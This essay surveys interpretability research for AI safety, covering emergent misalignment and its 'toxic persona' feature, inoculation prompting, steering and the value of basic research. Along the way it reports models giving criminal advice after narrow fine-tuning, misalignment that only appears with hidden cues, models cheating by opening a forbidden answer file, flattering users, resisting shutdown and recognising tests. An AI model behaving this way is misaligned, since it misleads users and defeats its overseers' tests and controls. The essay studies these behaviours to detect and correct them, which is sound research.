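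In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that training on wrong advice about health, law, money or car maintenance had the same effect as the code. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly.

To find out why, they compared the model's activations before and after the harmful training, using an SAE with 2.1 million features. They ranked the features by how much their activity had increased on a set of 44 test questions and kept the top 1,000. Then they steered the original model with each feature. Ten stood out because steering with them made the original model misbehave and removing them made the misaligned models behave better.

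The most powerful feature, called the "toxic persona" feature, activates on the speech of morally questionable characters in ordinary text and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Several of the others concern sarcasm.

This suggests that training on bad advice strengthens a model's tendency to imitate villains, which it learned, along with many other kinds of character, from the text it first trained on. Bad advice is more likely to come from a villain, and villains also do many other bad things. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found supporting evidence in four open-weight models. Steering single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models back almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these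 features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. They don't report whether removing those stories prevents the problem, which would be a stronger test of the explanation.

Wang and colleagues found SAEs faster to work with than simpler methods, which fits Nanda's view that SAEs are most useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. They also acknowledge that this was an easy case. They already knew how the model misbehaved, a grader could readily recognise the misbehaviour, and the harmful training had been short, so little else about the model had changed.

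### A warning before the tests notice

The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. Their standard tests detected misalignment when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, or when three quarters of the code was insecure. The feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, when the tests still showed no misalignment.

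Later results from Dubiński and colleagues suggest that this trace may not have been harmless and that the tests missed some misalignment. They also trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers, and asked the usual test questions. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the answers were misaligned. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure code. A model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. For GPT-4.1 the figure was 31.2%. Some misalignment appeared even with 5% insecure code.

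Cues unrelated to programming can also trigger misalignment. Another GPT-4o model was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. It behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

So the internal signal may have been detecting real misalignment that standard tests missed. The two teams trained different models on different mixtures, so confirming this would require measuring the feature and the effect of the cue in the same models. A developer who knows what the training data look like also has a black-box alternative, which is to write test questions that resemble the data, as Dubiński and colleagues did. The feature would be most valuable when developers don't know which part of a huge dataset is bad, and so can't guess the cue.

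### Correcting the model with better data

Once they had found the feature, Wang and colleagues could suppress the misalignment by steering against it. Further training also worked, and it requires no knowledge of personas. Training the misaligned model on about 120 examples of *secure* code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous case. The same amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%.

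Correcting a model with more data can also leave misalignment that standard tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and gave them up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests, but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code. This doesn't directly contradict the result with 120 examples, because secure code corrects the original mistake, while ordinary conversation doesn't show how to write code. Wang and colleagues noticed that a model corrected with secure code was less likely to write insecure code than one corrected with health advice. It is worth testing whether secure code also removes the misalignment that depends on cues, since this would show how far a developer can get with data alone.

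### Preventing the wrong lesson during training

Other methods try to stop the model from learning the wrong rule in the first place. Two of them work on activations.

*Persona vectors*, which Chen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, are directions for character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a description of a trait in words. An automated process then produces the two groups of activations for the usual averaging. Developers can monitor the resulting vector or subtract it from a finished model's activations. They can also add the vector for a bad trait during training. If the vector already supplies the trait that the data would otherwise teach, training changes the model's weights less to produce it. Developers stop adding the vector once training is over.

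*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, from Casademunt and colleagues, including Karvonen, Marks and Nanda, removes the directions for unwanted concepts so that the model has to fit the training data without them. It is closely related to SHIFT but intervenes during training, when the model is still learning a rule.

*Inoculation prompting* is the competing black-box method. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leaves it out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, for example, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. With "You always speak in Spanish" added to each example, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English.

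The same trick works on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it in models trained on insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, or unusual artistic tastes, such as a fondness for recorder music played out of tune. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. The instruction has to describe the problem, since a similar instruction that didn't mention it had no effect.

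Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising to the model, so training puts less pressure on it to change its behaviour in general. To test this, they first taught a small model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. Telling it "You are Bob" during a second round of training then worked almost as well as telling it to speak Spanish. A matching experiment with an assistant called Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well.

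Inoculation prompting is nearly the same idea as adding a persona vector during training. Both induce the bad behaviour from outside the weights, so training doesn't need to change the weights to produce it. Inoculation prompting is clearly more convenient, since it takes one sentence and no access to activations. Tan and colleagues mention persona vectors and concept ablation as alternatives but don't compare their method with either, so their results don't show which prevents more misalignment. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic has already used inoculation prompting in training its production models.

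But inoculation prompting also leaves misalignment that depends on cues. Tan and colleagues noticed that telling an inoculated model "You write *secure* code" could bring the misalignment back. Dubiński and colleagues found the same for harmless instructions that resembled the inoculation prompt, and for some with the opposite meaning. The effect shrank but didn't disappear when the model had written its own training examples or when the examples included reasoning. They still consider inoculation useful because it often removes the misalignment that appears without a cue.

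It is unclear whether the methods that use activations avoid this. Like an inoculation prompt, a persona vector is present during training and absent afterwards, so the model might learn to depend on it. Concept ablation gives the model nothing extra to depend on, but the model might find another way to represent the same concept. A useful comparison would train a model with each of the three methods on the same data and then test with cues, because all three could easily look perfect on the standard questions.

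Studying internals has already helped with one part of this problem, predicting which prompts bring suppressed behaviour back. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that did so most strongly produced activations close to those produced by the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted the strength of the effect better than comparing the prompts' text did. A developer could use it to search for dangerous cues without guessing what they look like.

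### Is clean data the deciding factor?

One possible explanation for the mixed record is that using a model's internals helps most when clean data are hard to obtain. SHIFT fits this well, because Marks and colleagues deliberately worked without balanced biographies. The correction of GPT-4o also fits, because correct examples were easy to write and 120 of them achieved much of what steering could.

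The hiring study does not fit this explanation. Pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name are among the easiest clean data to make, and the directions came from synthetic examples. The edit worked better than instructions because no one could foresee every job advertisement and write an instruction that worked for all of them. The search for cues after inoculation is difficult for a similar reason, because there are so many possible prompts. Patient records are the opposite case, and they don't fit either. It is hard to find real records in which race is unrelated to anything medical, yet switching off the features for race achieved very little.

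A better explanation is that editing internals works when someone can name the unwanted property and the model represents it separately from what the task requires. Race and gender met both conditions in hiring. In the patient records, the model probably didn't represent the unwanted property separately. With emergent misalignment, nobody could name the property at first, and the SAE was mainly useful for finding a candidate. Whether data are easy to get still matters, because it affects whether editing is worth the effort even when it works.

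Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT with a more worrying case in mind. If people train an advanced model by rating its answers, "behave well" and "get approval from the rater" may fit the ratings equally well. Clean data would have to come from situations where the two differ, and people may be unable to recognise those situations. A method like SHIFT would be most valuable in this case, but the features would also be hardest for a person to judge. A feature that responds to "she" is clearly about gender, whereas a feature for pleasing the rater might respond to much the same texts as a feature for being helpful.

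Researchers could measure how much clean data an understanding of internals replaces. They could give the ordinary classifier 10, 50 and then 250 biographies of female professors and male nurses, and see when it reaches SHIFT's 89% accuracy on the worst group. If 50 are enough, SHIFT saves an afternoon of labelling. If it takes thousands, the method would be worth developing for problems where nobody can get even 50.

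## Whether one finding about internals has served several problems

Researchers have edited activations along a direction both to narrow racial gaps in simulated hiring decisions and to lower Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. Misuse probes and persona vectors also rely on the idea that many concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations. This finding is at least as good a candidate for a shared input as any other about model internals, so if it doesn't qualify, the others probably don't either.

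### From word vectors to steering

An early, well-known use was to reduce bias. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues studied word embeddings, the fixed vectors that language software then used to represent words. Earlier research had shown that adding and subtracting these vectors could capture relationships between words, so that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Bolukbasi and colleagues took the differences between pairs such as "she" and "he" and found the direction those differences shared. Occupations were spread along this direction, with "homemaker" towards the female end. They removed the component along this direction from words that should have nothing to do with gender.

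Karvonen and Marks's edit for job applicants, published nine years later, differs only in moving the score to a midpoint instead of to zero.

The 2016 edit removed less than it seemed to. In 2019 Gonen and Goldberg showed that "nurse" was still close to "receptionist" afterwards, so a program could still predict which words people associate with women. Ravfogel and colleagues went further in 2020 by training a linear classifier to detect gender, removing the direction it used, and repeating this on what was left until no such classifier did better than chance. Researchers call this concept erasure, and Orgad and colleagues list it among the ways to reduce privacy risks and remove unwanted behaviour. By 2023 several groups were also using directions to steer language models.

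That year, in a paper on representation engineering, Zou and colleagues, including Hendrycks, tested how widely one recipe would work. They applied it to honesty, morality, power-seeking, emotion, harmful requests, bias and memorised text, in models that are now long out of date. The recipe, as Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AxBench*, is to take many pairs of activations, subtract one from the other in each pair, rescale each difference to length one, and find the axis along which the differences vary most. Zou and colleagues reported that a direction found from racial stereotypes also reduced stereotypes about gender and occupation. If so, a single fact about the model, and not just a shared method, helped with several kinds of bias.

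Later tools for other problems built directly on this work. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took the honest and dishonest instructions for their deception probe from it, and some of the original researchers went on to develop circuit breaking, a defense against jailbreaks.

A more recent method covers several problems at once. In November 2026 Goodfire used probes during training to reward models for how they reached an answer as well as for correct answers. In one test, the models had maths puzzles and a file of answers they weren't supposed to open. Under ordinary training, they learned to open it almost every time. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the technique sharply reduced cheating. It could also make models less eager to tell users what they wanted to hear, and discourage medical-image models from relying on misleading cues. But the models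 tested were about 1/300th the size of the leading ones, and Nanda's worry that training against a probe teaches a model to defeat it applies to this method too.

### Did knowledge spread, or a recipe?

Some of these tools didn't depend on the idea that concepts are directions. Most engineers would first try fitting a weighted sum of activations to labelled examples, whatever they believed about concepts. According to Barez and colleagues, Elman was already analysing a network's activations by their main axes of variation in 1991. Misuse probes might well exist today even if nobody had proposed the idea.

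The finding contributed more to steering and erasure. Researchers would have little reason to try adding a fixed vector in the middle of a network unless they expected the model to become, say, more honest and still write sensible sentences.

Even so, little knowledge passed from one problem to another. Teams shared a method and the very general fact that training produces directions, but nobody needed to know why it does, and each team still had to find its own direction, layer and wording. When researchers tried to reuse a deception probe on other kinds of lie, it often failed. Specific facts about models have mostly not helped with more than one problem. The main exception is where a model represents that it is being tested, because that representation affects every behavioural test.

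The history doesn't clearly favour funding either general or targeted research. Arithmetic on word vectors came from general research, a project on bias turned it into a tool, and people working on other problems adapted that tool.

### Five hundred concepts

Researchers can adopt a method for many problems even if it does worse on each of them than the alternatives. Wu and colleagues compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They had 144 examples for each concept, half of which expressed it. They used each method to try to make the models work the concept into answers to ordinary instructions.

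A language model gave each answer three marks from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low mark reduces it sharply. An answer with marks of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, but a fluent answer that expresses the concept and ignores the instruction scores zero. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths and chose the best one for each concept using a separate set of instructions. They also tested how well the methods detect a concept in a text.

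| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, which learns edits to activations | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' new method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Averaging | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Zou and colleagues' recipe | 0.127 | 0.712 |
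| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not applicable | 0.914 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts and nearly the worst for steering. Evidently, the direction that best detects a concept often differs from the one that makes a model express it. The claim that "concepts are directions" omits this difference, which matters in practice. Counting words detected concepts nearly as well, so the detection scores are less impressive than they look.

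Prompting also improved with the larger model, from an average score of 0.71 to 1.07, while averaging stayed at 0.24. Two model sizes give only weak evidence of a trend, but this result counts against the hope that steering will matter more as models improve.

AxBench tests concepts that a user could simply ask for, the way anyone can tell a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Steering has been most useful for safety where telling the model is unreliable, as with the hiring decisions, and AxBench has no such cases. Steering is clearly a poor general replacement for prompts, but this evidence doesn't show that it is useless.

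The ranking also obscures a contribution from research on internals. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as a fine-tuning baseline, but Orgad and colleagues credit interpretability findings with inspiring the family of methods it belongs to. LoReFT came second, ahead of steering and of LoRA, a standard way of fine-tuning.

SAEs have since improved. Wu and colleagues had used the labelled examples to choose SAE features, which raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled the features with a different supervised procedure, and their SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA. This suggests that much of the earlier trouble came from picking the wrong features. However, LoRA scored well below prompting, and supervised selection gives up the main attraction of SAEs, which is not having to say in advance what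 to look for. Labelled examples are also cheap, at less than a cent per concept in AxBench.

### What citations show

A comparison of finished methods can't measure what their developers learned from earlier work. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) looked for the influence of earlier research by building a citation graph of 185,384 papers around two leading conferences on language processing from 2018 to 2023, and by surveying 138 people in the field.

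A random 2023 paper on interpretability and analysis had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper from that year. Most citations of interpretability and analysis papers came from outside the subfield. Among survey respondents who worked on other subjects, 60% said this research gave them ideas and 65% said it changed how they thought about models' abilities and limits. Most respondents thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but not impossible. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than the others did.

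The influence was weaker on highly cited work. Of the 50 most-cited papers outside the subfield, 28 were not highly influenced by any interpretability or analysis paper, and Mosbach and colleagues conclude that findings from the subfield probably don't drive such work. They did find many lesser-known methods that build on these findings. Orgad and colleagues, who include Mosbach, later described the impact as mostly conceptual.

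These data can't show whether studying internals is a shared input, partly because the category is so broad. It includes any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave, even if the work never examined a system's internals. Respondents rated this research most important for bias, with 72% calling it very important. But for new bias methods, Mosbach and colleagues cite datasets of stereotypes, which work as black-box tests.

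A citation also doesn't show whether the later work would have happened anyway. One respondent complained that the survey asked only whether interpretability was useful, when it might be useful and still not be the best use of limited time and money. Funders need to know whether it is the best use, and they can't learn that by counting citations. The study may also understate the influence of work on internals, since it left out the big machine learning conferences and the blogs where much of the mechanistic research appears.

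### Training a network to be readable

Researchers need little understanding of a model to use directions in it, so the success of directions is weak evidence about whether deeper understanding would help with several problems. Gao's team at OpenAI is trying to reach that deeper understanding by training small models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others.

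One of the team's circuits determines whether quoted text in a program ends with a single or a double quotation mark. An early part of the model detects that a quotation has begun and records which mark opened it. A later attention head copies that record forward from the opening mark's position, and the model outputs the matching mark. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao writes that a person can often understand such a circuit fully in a day.

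Most of the model is still hard to interpret. Gao says that random neurons are generally much less readable than those in the circuits the team isolated, and accepts that the approach can't scale to the leading models by itself. The team hopes to make a readable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, and learn from it which patterns recur in larger models. Researchers might also connect a sparse model to an existing one and use it to explain a narrow range of the larger model's behaviour.

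A mathematician commenting on the essay asked whether every small region of data might have its own explanation, with none that covers them all. If networks are like that, a developer might learn nothing about an unfamiliar attack from a circuit found on familiar inputs.

To count as a shared input, sparse circuits would have to explain something in a model that people use, such as how it recognises that it is being tested, and let developers predict when a safeguard will fail. Those findings would then have to save work on a second problem, such as misuse. Explaining how a model handles quotation marks is a reasonable start, but it falls far short of these requirements.

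### Are ordinary neurons readable already?

Nick Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. If he is right, researchers could study existing models directly, which would be a much faster route.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata thinks that most neurons that respond to several things respond to things with a common thread. For example, one neuron learned to detect "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". If superposition is the reason a neuron responds to several things, those things are unrelated and reading neurons one at a time is hopeless.

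The best-known mixed neuron, in an old image model, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports Cammarata's new interpretation that the neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction.

Comparing 1.7% of neurons in 2023 with 90% now is unfair, as thezvi points out, because the older figure came from a different model, GPT-2 XL. When Cammarata returned to that model with modern tools, about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. That is still a large improvement, but the share depends on what counts as one meaning. Cammarata says it varies with how many weak activations one includes, and that the precise number matters less than why things share a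 neuron.

Nanda objects that the essay's definition of a "single meaning" is too loose and that several of its examples still seem to mix meanings. This is a serious problem because a clever observer can find something in common between almost any two things. Researchers can guard against it by checking whether a description predicts what the neuron does on new text.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports such checks on another Qwen model. Given only a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy contrast. In a harder, more informative test, the researchers switched a neuron off, then replaced its strong activations with ones that a model had simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage caused by switching the neuron off.

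That is progress on the kind of replacement test Greenblatt and Nanda debated. But it concerns one neuron at a time, and small errors could add up if someone replaced thousands together.

Tigges and colleagues also silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep to limit the error to the same rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number rose about twentyfold. Reading every neuron that matters for one word therefore means reading more neurons in a larger model, even if each one is clearer.

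Part of the disagreement may come from looking at what activates a neuron rather than what the neuron does. Shone and Dunlap (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, 2026) describe a neuron that responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", as in John the Ripper and the apostle. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

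None of this answers Nanda's worry about completeness. A neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks, and labels for the individual neurons wouldn't reveal that plan.

### What a map of neurons would have to deliver

The most relevant test so far is in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which tried neurons on several safety tasks. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training anything on labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering models, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

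They also helped explain why attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge often fail. Most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide hazardous cybersecurity knowledge instead of removing it.

Advocates of general understanding have been promising this breadth. On detection and steering, though, the neurons at best matched existing tools, so the gain there is convenience. They are most likely to add something in auditing and in checking whether knowledge is really gone, where people often don't know what to look for.

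In a convincing test, researchers would finalize the descriptions of a model's neurons before anyone chose the tasks. Separate teams would then use them on, say, a new type of jailbreak, an unfamiliar kind of lie and a bias nobody had measured, and compete with teams that had the same budget for prompts, labelled examples and ordinary probes. If the teams using the descriptions did better on two of the three tasks, the descriptions would reasonably count as a shared input. Those teams might lead only at the start, before anyone had labelled examples, and fall behind a week later, but even a temporary lead could be valuable if getting results that week mattered.

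Cammarata predicts that mapping a whole network may be easier than finding only the part responsible for deception, because explaining one part limits the possible explanations of the parts around it. On this view, "deception" is a rough label for many smaller mechanisms. That fits the finding that deception probes transfer poorly from one kind of lie to another. A good map should let researchers predict these failures.

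### Were the tools ready when new problems appeared?

Ngo's argument for basic research depends on problems that nobody has foreseen, and several surprises in recent models offer a rough test of it.

| Surprise | What helped | Contribution of research on internals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattered users to an extreme degree | Informal analysis, better training, a new system prompt | None that the public knows of |
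| Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown | Reading its reasoning and rewording the prompt | None needed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised its tests | Subtracting a direction | Made the tests partly usable again |
| Narrow training caused broad misalignment | An SAE and a small amount of correct data | Suggested a cause |
| Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian | A natural language autoencoder and a search of the training data | Suggested where to look |

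Research on internals helped in three of the five cases. The proportion means little because these are cases that somebody chose to write about, but the three successes show that such methods can help with a new problem.

Steering and SAEs already existed when emergent misalignment and the trouble with Sonnet 4.5's tests appeared in 2025, so researchers could apply them almost immediately. This mattered most for Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic had to judge the model before releasing it and had little time to invent a method. Emergent misalignment came from an experiment, and no release depended on explaining it, so having a tool ready probably saved only some months of research.

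Sonnet 4.5 is a weaker example of an unforeseen problem than it seems, because Christiano had already named this kind of failure as a main target of his research. The surprise was when the problem happened and how badly it affected the tests. A developer who took the warning seriously could have built a tool specifically for this kind of failure years earlier.

Emergent misalignment did surprise researchers, but fine-tuning was also available and removed nearly all the misalignment that the standard tests could detect. The SAE added the explanation that the model was imitating a villain.

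In both cases, a fairly simple method worked without a complete circuit or a map of the network. Nobody used knowledge of internals to predict emergent misalignment before Betley and colleagues found it. If a map of a model's neurons let developers predict which narrow training sets will change its behaviour everywhere, they could avoid such a failure instead of explaining it afterwards.

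## How far the comparison with basic science holds

When emergent misalignment appeared, researchers could use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that other people had built without that problem in mind. Advocates of general understanding expect this to keep happening, because they think basic science works this way. Their comparison combines two claims. The first is that basic research helps with many applications, including some nobody has thought of yet. The second is that targeted research would have to reach the same applications one at a time. People have been testing both claims since the 1960s, and the second has held up less well.

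### Why companies neglect basic research

The economist Richard Nelson made the best-known argument for the comparison in 1959. An inventor can usually see many possible routes to a goal without knowing which will work. Someone who understands the subject better wastes less time on routes that fail, so new knowledge lowers the expected cost of every invention that draws on it. It is hard to predict which inventions those will be. DuPont's polymer research became a fibre project only after somebody dipped a rod into the molten material and pulled out a thread. That project produced nylon, which was used in clothes, cars and military equipment.

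Companies pay for research only when they expect to earn back the cost. Suppose a project costs $10 million and is worth $3 million to each of six industries. Society would gain $18 million, but a company that operates in only two of the industries would gain $6 million and turn the project down. The same company would spend $10 million on a narrower project worth $12 million in its own industries.

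This is a good argument for public funding, but a much weaker one for preferring general research to targeted research. A foundation that cares about deception, misuse and bias alike already counts the benefits to everyone, so it doesn't need to correct for undervaluing general research. It should compare the $18 million with what its money would buy elsewhere.

Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, still agreed with most of the old paper. In the essay's abstract, he described the range of inventions that basic research helps as "unpredictable, but often large". But he no longer thought economists should treat the uncertainty as a set of known odds, because in many real cases nobody had imagined the route that research eventually took, let alone given it a probability. If that is right, the 40% chance of an unforeseen problem in the worked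 calculation may not estimate anything. Nelson came to see technology as evolving, with many people trying competing ideas and finding out only later which were good. That is a reason to fund several approaches, though it doesn't settle how much each should get.

### Twenty weapon systems

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense tried to measure what it had gained from years of funding research. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) examined 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes and a night-vision scope. Teams of scientists and engineers looked for technology that each system's predecessor had lacked, then traced it back to the people who first had the idea and showed that it could work. They called each of these contributions an event and documented 710 of them, perhaps a third to a half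 of what a longer search would have found.

In early results published in 1967, Sherwin and Isenson classified 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, about two events in 700, came from undirected science, meaning research done to extend knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem. Nearly 95% of the events responded to a recognised defence need.

The final report also contains evidence that targeted research can serve more than one application. Although 61% of the events aimed to meet the requirements of a specific system, over 80% found a use in more than one weapon system. Only an estimated 20% did so within the systems that the teams studied. These uses were all military, however, so they are more like a jailbreak filter helping with another kind of misuse than like one helping with bias.

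The method made it hard to find contributions from undirected science. The teams ignored everything before 1945 and left out whatever a weapon shared with its predecessor. An old missile and a new one both depend on Newton's laws, so the teams didn't count Newton's laws. They also gave the transistor no more weight than a minor improvement to a component. Isenson, who directed the project, thought people who only wanted a smaller, tougher amplifier could hardly have invented the transistor without knowing the relevant physics.

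Sherwin and Isenson did not question the value of undirected science over fifty years or more, but they thought it reached engineers mainly in condensed form, through established theories, handbooks and university courses. Interpretability may reach engineers in a similar way. An engineer who builds a misuse probe has probably absorbed the idea that concepts are directions without reading any of the papers behind it.

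### Looking further back

The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) reached the opposite conclusion. Its researchers studied magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and a laboratory technique called matrix isolation. They traced the origins of all five to "non-mission" research, done for the sake of knowledge.

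| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers traced | 20 military systems, compared with their predecessors | 5 civilian innovations |
| Earliest research they counted | 1945 | 1850s |
| Share of events from research with no application in mind | 0.3% | about 70% |
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation, which funds basic research |

The time window explains much of the difference. Hindsight's rules would have excluded most of the history of ferrites, for example, which runs from crystal chemistry in 1895 to the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s.

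The TRACES figures allow a rough check of how much the window matters. About 70% of the non-mission events had already happened 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. Of every 100 events, 70 were non-mission, and about 21 of those would remain if the researchers had counted only the 20 years before the innovation. If the other 30 events all followed the mission-oriented pattern, about 19 of them would remain, and the non-mission share would fall from 70% to 53%. If all 30 remained, because development work tends to come late, the non-mission share would fall to 41%.

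Either figure is still far above 0.3%, so the window can't be the whole explanation. The choice of cases probably also matters a lot. A better version of an existing missile needs less new science than the first video recorder. The TRACES researchers also had more freedom to decide what counted as non-mission research. Each study supported the kind of research its sponsor most wanted to fund.

Both results could be right about their own cases. Someone improving a jailbreak classifier over the next year is in a similar position to the missile engineers, and should expect most of the gains to come from recent, targeted work. A reliable way to check whether a system far more capable than people is honest would be a new kind of method, and TRACES is the better guide to where that might come from. TRACES is also more discouraging, because the developments it studied took so long.

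### Starting from the grants

Hindsight and TRACES both started with something that worked and traced it back to earlier research, so neither could include research that led nowhere. A funder needs to know how often each kind of research leads to something that works, which requires starting with the research and following what came of it.

*The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) tracks the patents linked to 365,380 grants, nearly all those that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2007. About 8% led directly to a patent, while 31% produced research that a private company's patent later cited. Only 5% produced research cited in a patent on a marketed drug.

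Li and colleagues found no systematic relationship between how basic a grant was and how likely a patent was to cite it. Patents cited 35% of grants aimed at a disease and 30% of the rest. Patents on marketed drugs cited the two groups at about the same rate, though grants not aimed at a disease seemed to take longer to be cited. Research on simple organisms, which scientists often use to study basic biology, led to patents almost as often as research on more complex organisms.

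That result is awkward both for people who dismiss general research and for those who promise much more from it than from targeted work. It is an imperfect test of breadth, because a grant cited by one patent counts the same as a grant cited by patents on ten diseases. The count also misses influence that reaches a patent through a chain of papers, so it probably understates the influence of basic research.

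The researchers followed citations across disease areas, so a grant from the National Cancer Institute could get credit for a patent on an AIDS treatment. Because such a grant was meant to fight cancer, the spillover shows that targeted funding can have broad benefits too. This makes it weaker support for the idea of a shared input than it first appears.

A citation doesn't prove that the patent depended on the grant. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) gives stronger evidence of causation by using quirks in the NIH's rules for reviewing proposals, which gave some research areas more money for reasons unrelated to their promise. In the 2015 version of the study, an extra $10 million in funding led to a net gain of 2.3 private-sector patents. According to NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting*, the funding did not crowd out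 companies' investment in other research areas. So public research does cause later inventions, but this estimate doesn't compare basic research with applied research.

Mansfield (1991), in *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation*, asked companies about new products that would have been delayed by a year or more without recent academic research. The answers depend on executives' judgement, but this is the comparison a funder needs, and the people who build misuse probes could make it too.

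### Research with a use in mind

Nelson also assumed in 1959 that basic researchers work with little interest in practical uses. The history of the transistor changed his view. At Bell Laboratories, William Shockley's team built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not as they had predicted. Shockley realised that the existing theory was wrong or incomplete, and the theoretical work that followed led to a Nobel Prize.

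In the 1990s, Donald Stokes named this kind of research "Pasteur's Quadrant". He asked separately whether researchers seek deep understanding and whether they have a use in mind, which people usually treat as one question. Niels Bohr wanted to understand the atom, and Thomas Edison wanted inventions that worked. Louis Pasteur had both aims, since he studied microbes to understand them and to prevent disease. Nelson cites two surveys in which industrial research executives named the academic fields that had helped them most, and most of those fields were in Pasteur's Quadrant.

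Hindsight fits this better than you would expect from its 0.3% figure. Four bodies of scientific work mattered to many of the weapon systems: information and filter theory, inertial guidance, rocket engines and propellants, and transistor technology. In each case, most of the research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew the design engineers' problems in detail.

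Some of the best work on model internals also combines explanation with practical use. OpenAI researchers studying emergent misalignment proposed an explanation of why narrow training has broad effects and found a way to reverse those effects. Because the same study produced both results, it would be odd to make a funder choose between them.

The label is easy to abuse, though, since researchers can mention safety in the introduction to almost any interpretability paper. A fairer standard is whether the practical problem changed what the researchers did. The Google DeepMind team's work on SAE reconstruction scores doesn't meet this standard, but its later test of SAE probes on misuse does.

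### Galileo, electricity and genetics

Advocates of open-ended research usually argue from famous examples. Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* describes how Galileo pointed a telescope at the sky in 1609, with no practical reason to do so, and found moons around Jupiter. The story also shows practical work helping science, since Venetian glassmakers had learned to make fine lenses for spectacles and a Dutch spectacle-maker had applied for a patent on the spyglass the year before. When a reader objected that Galileo was already trying to answer a major question, whether the Earth goes round the Sun, Bau agreed and revised the essay. The story is still a good example of curiosity leading to a discovery, but Galileo's curiosity was directed at a specific question.

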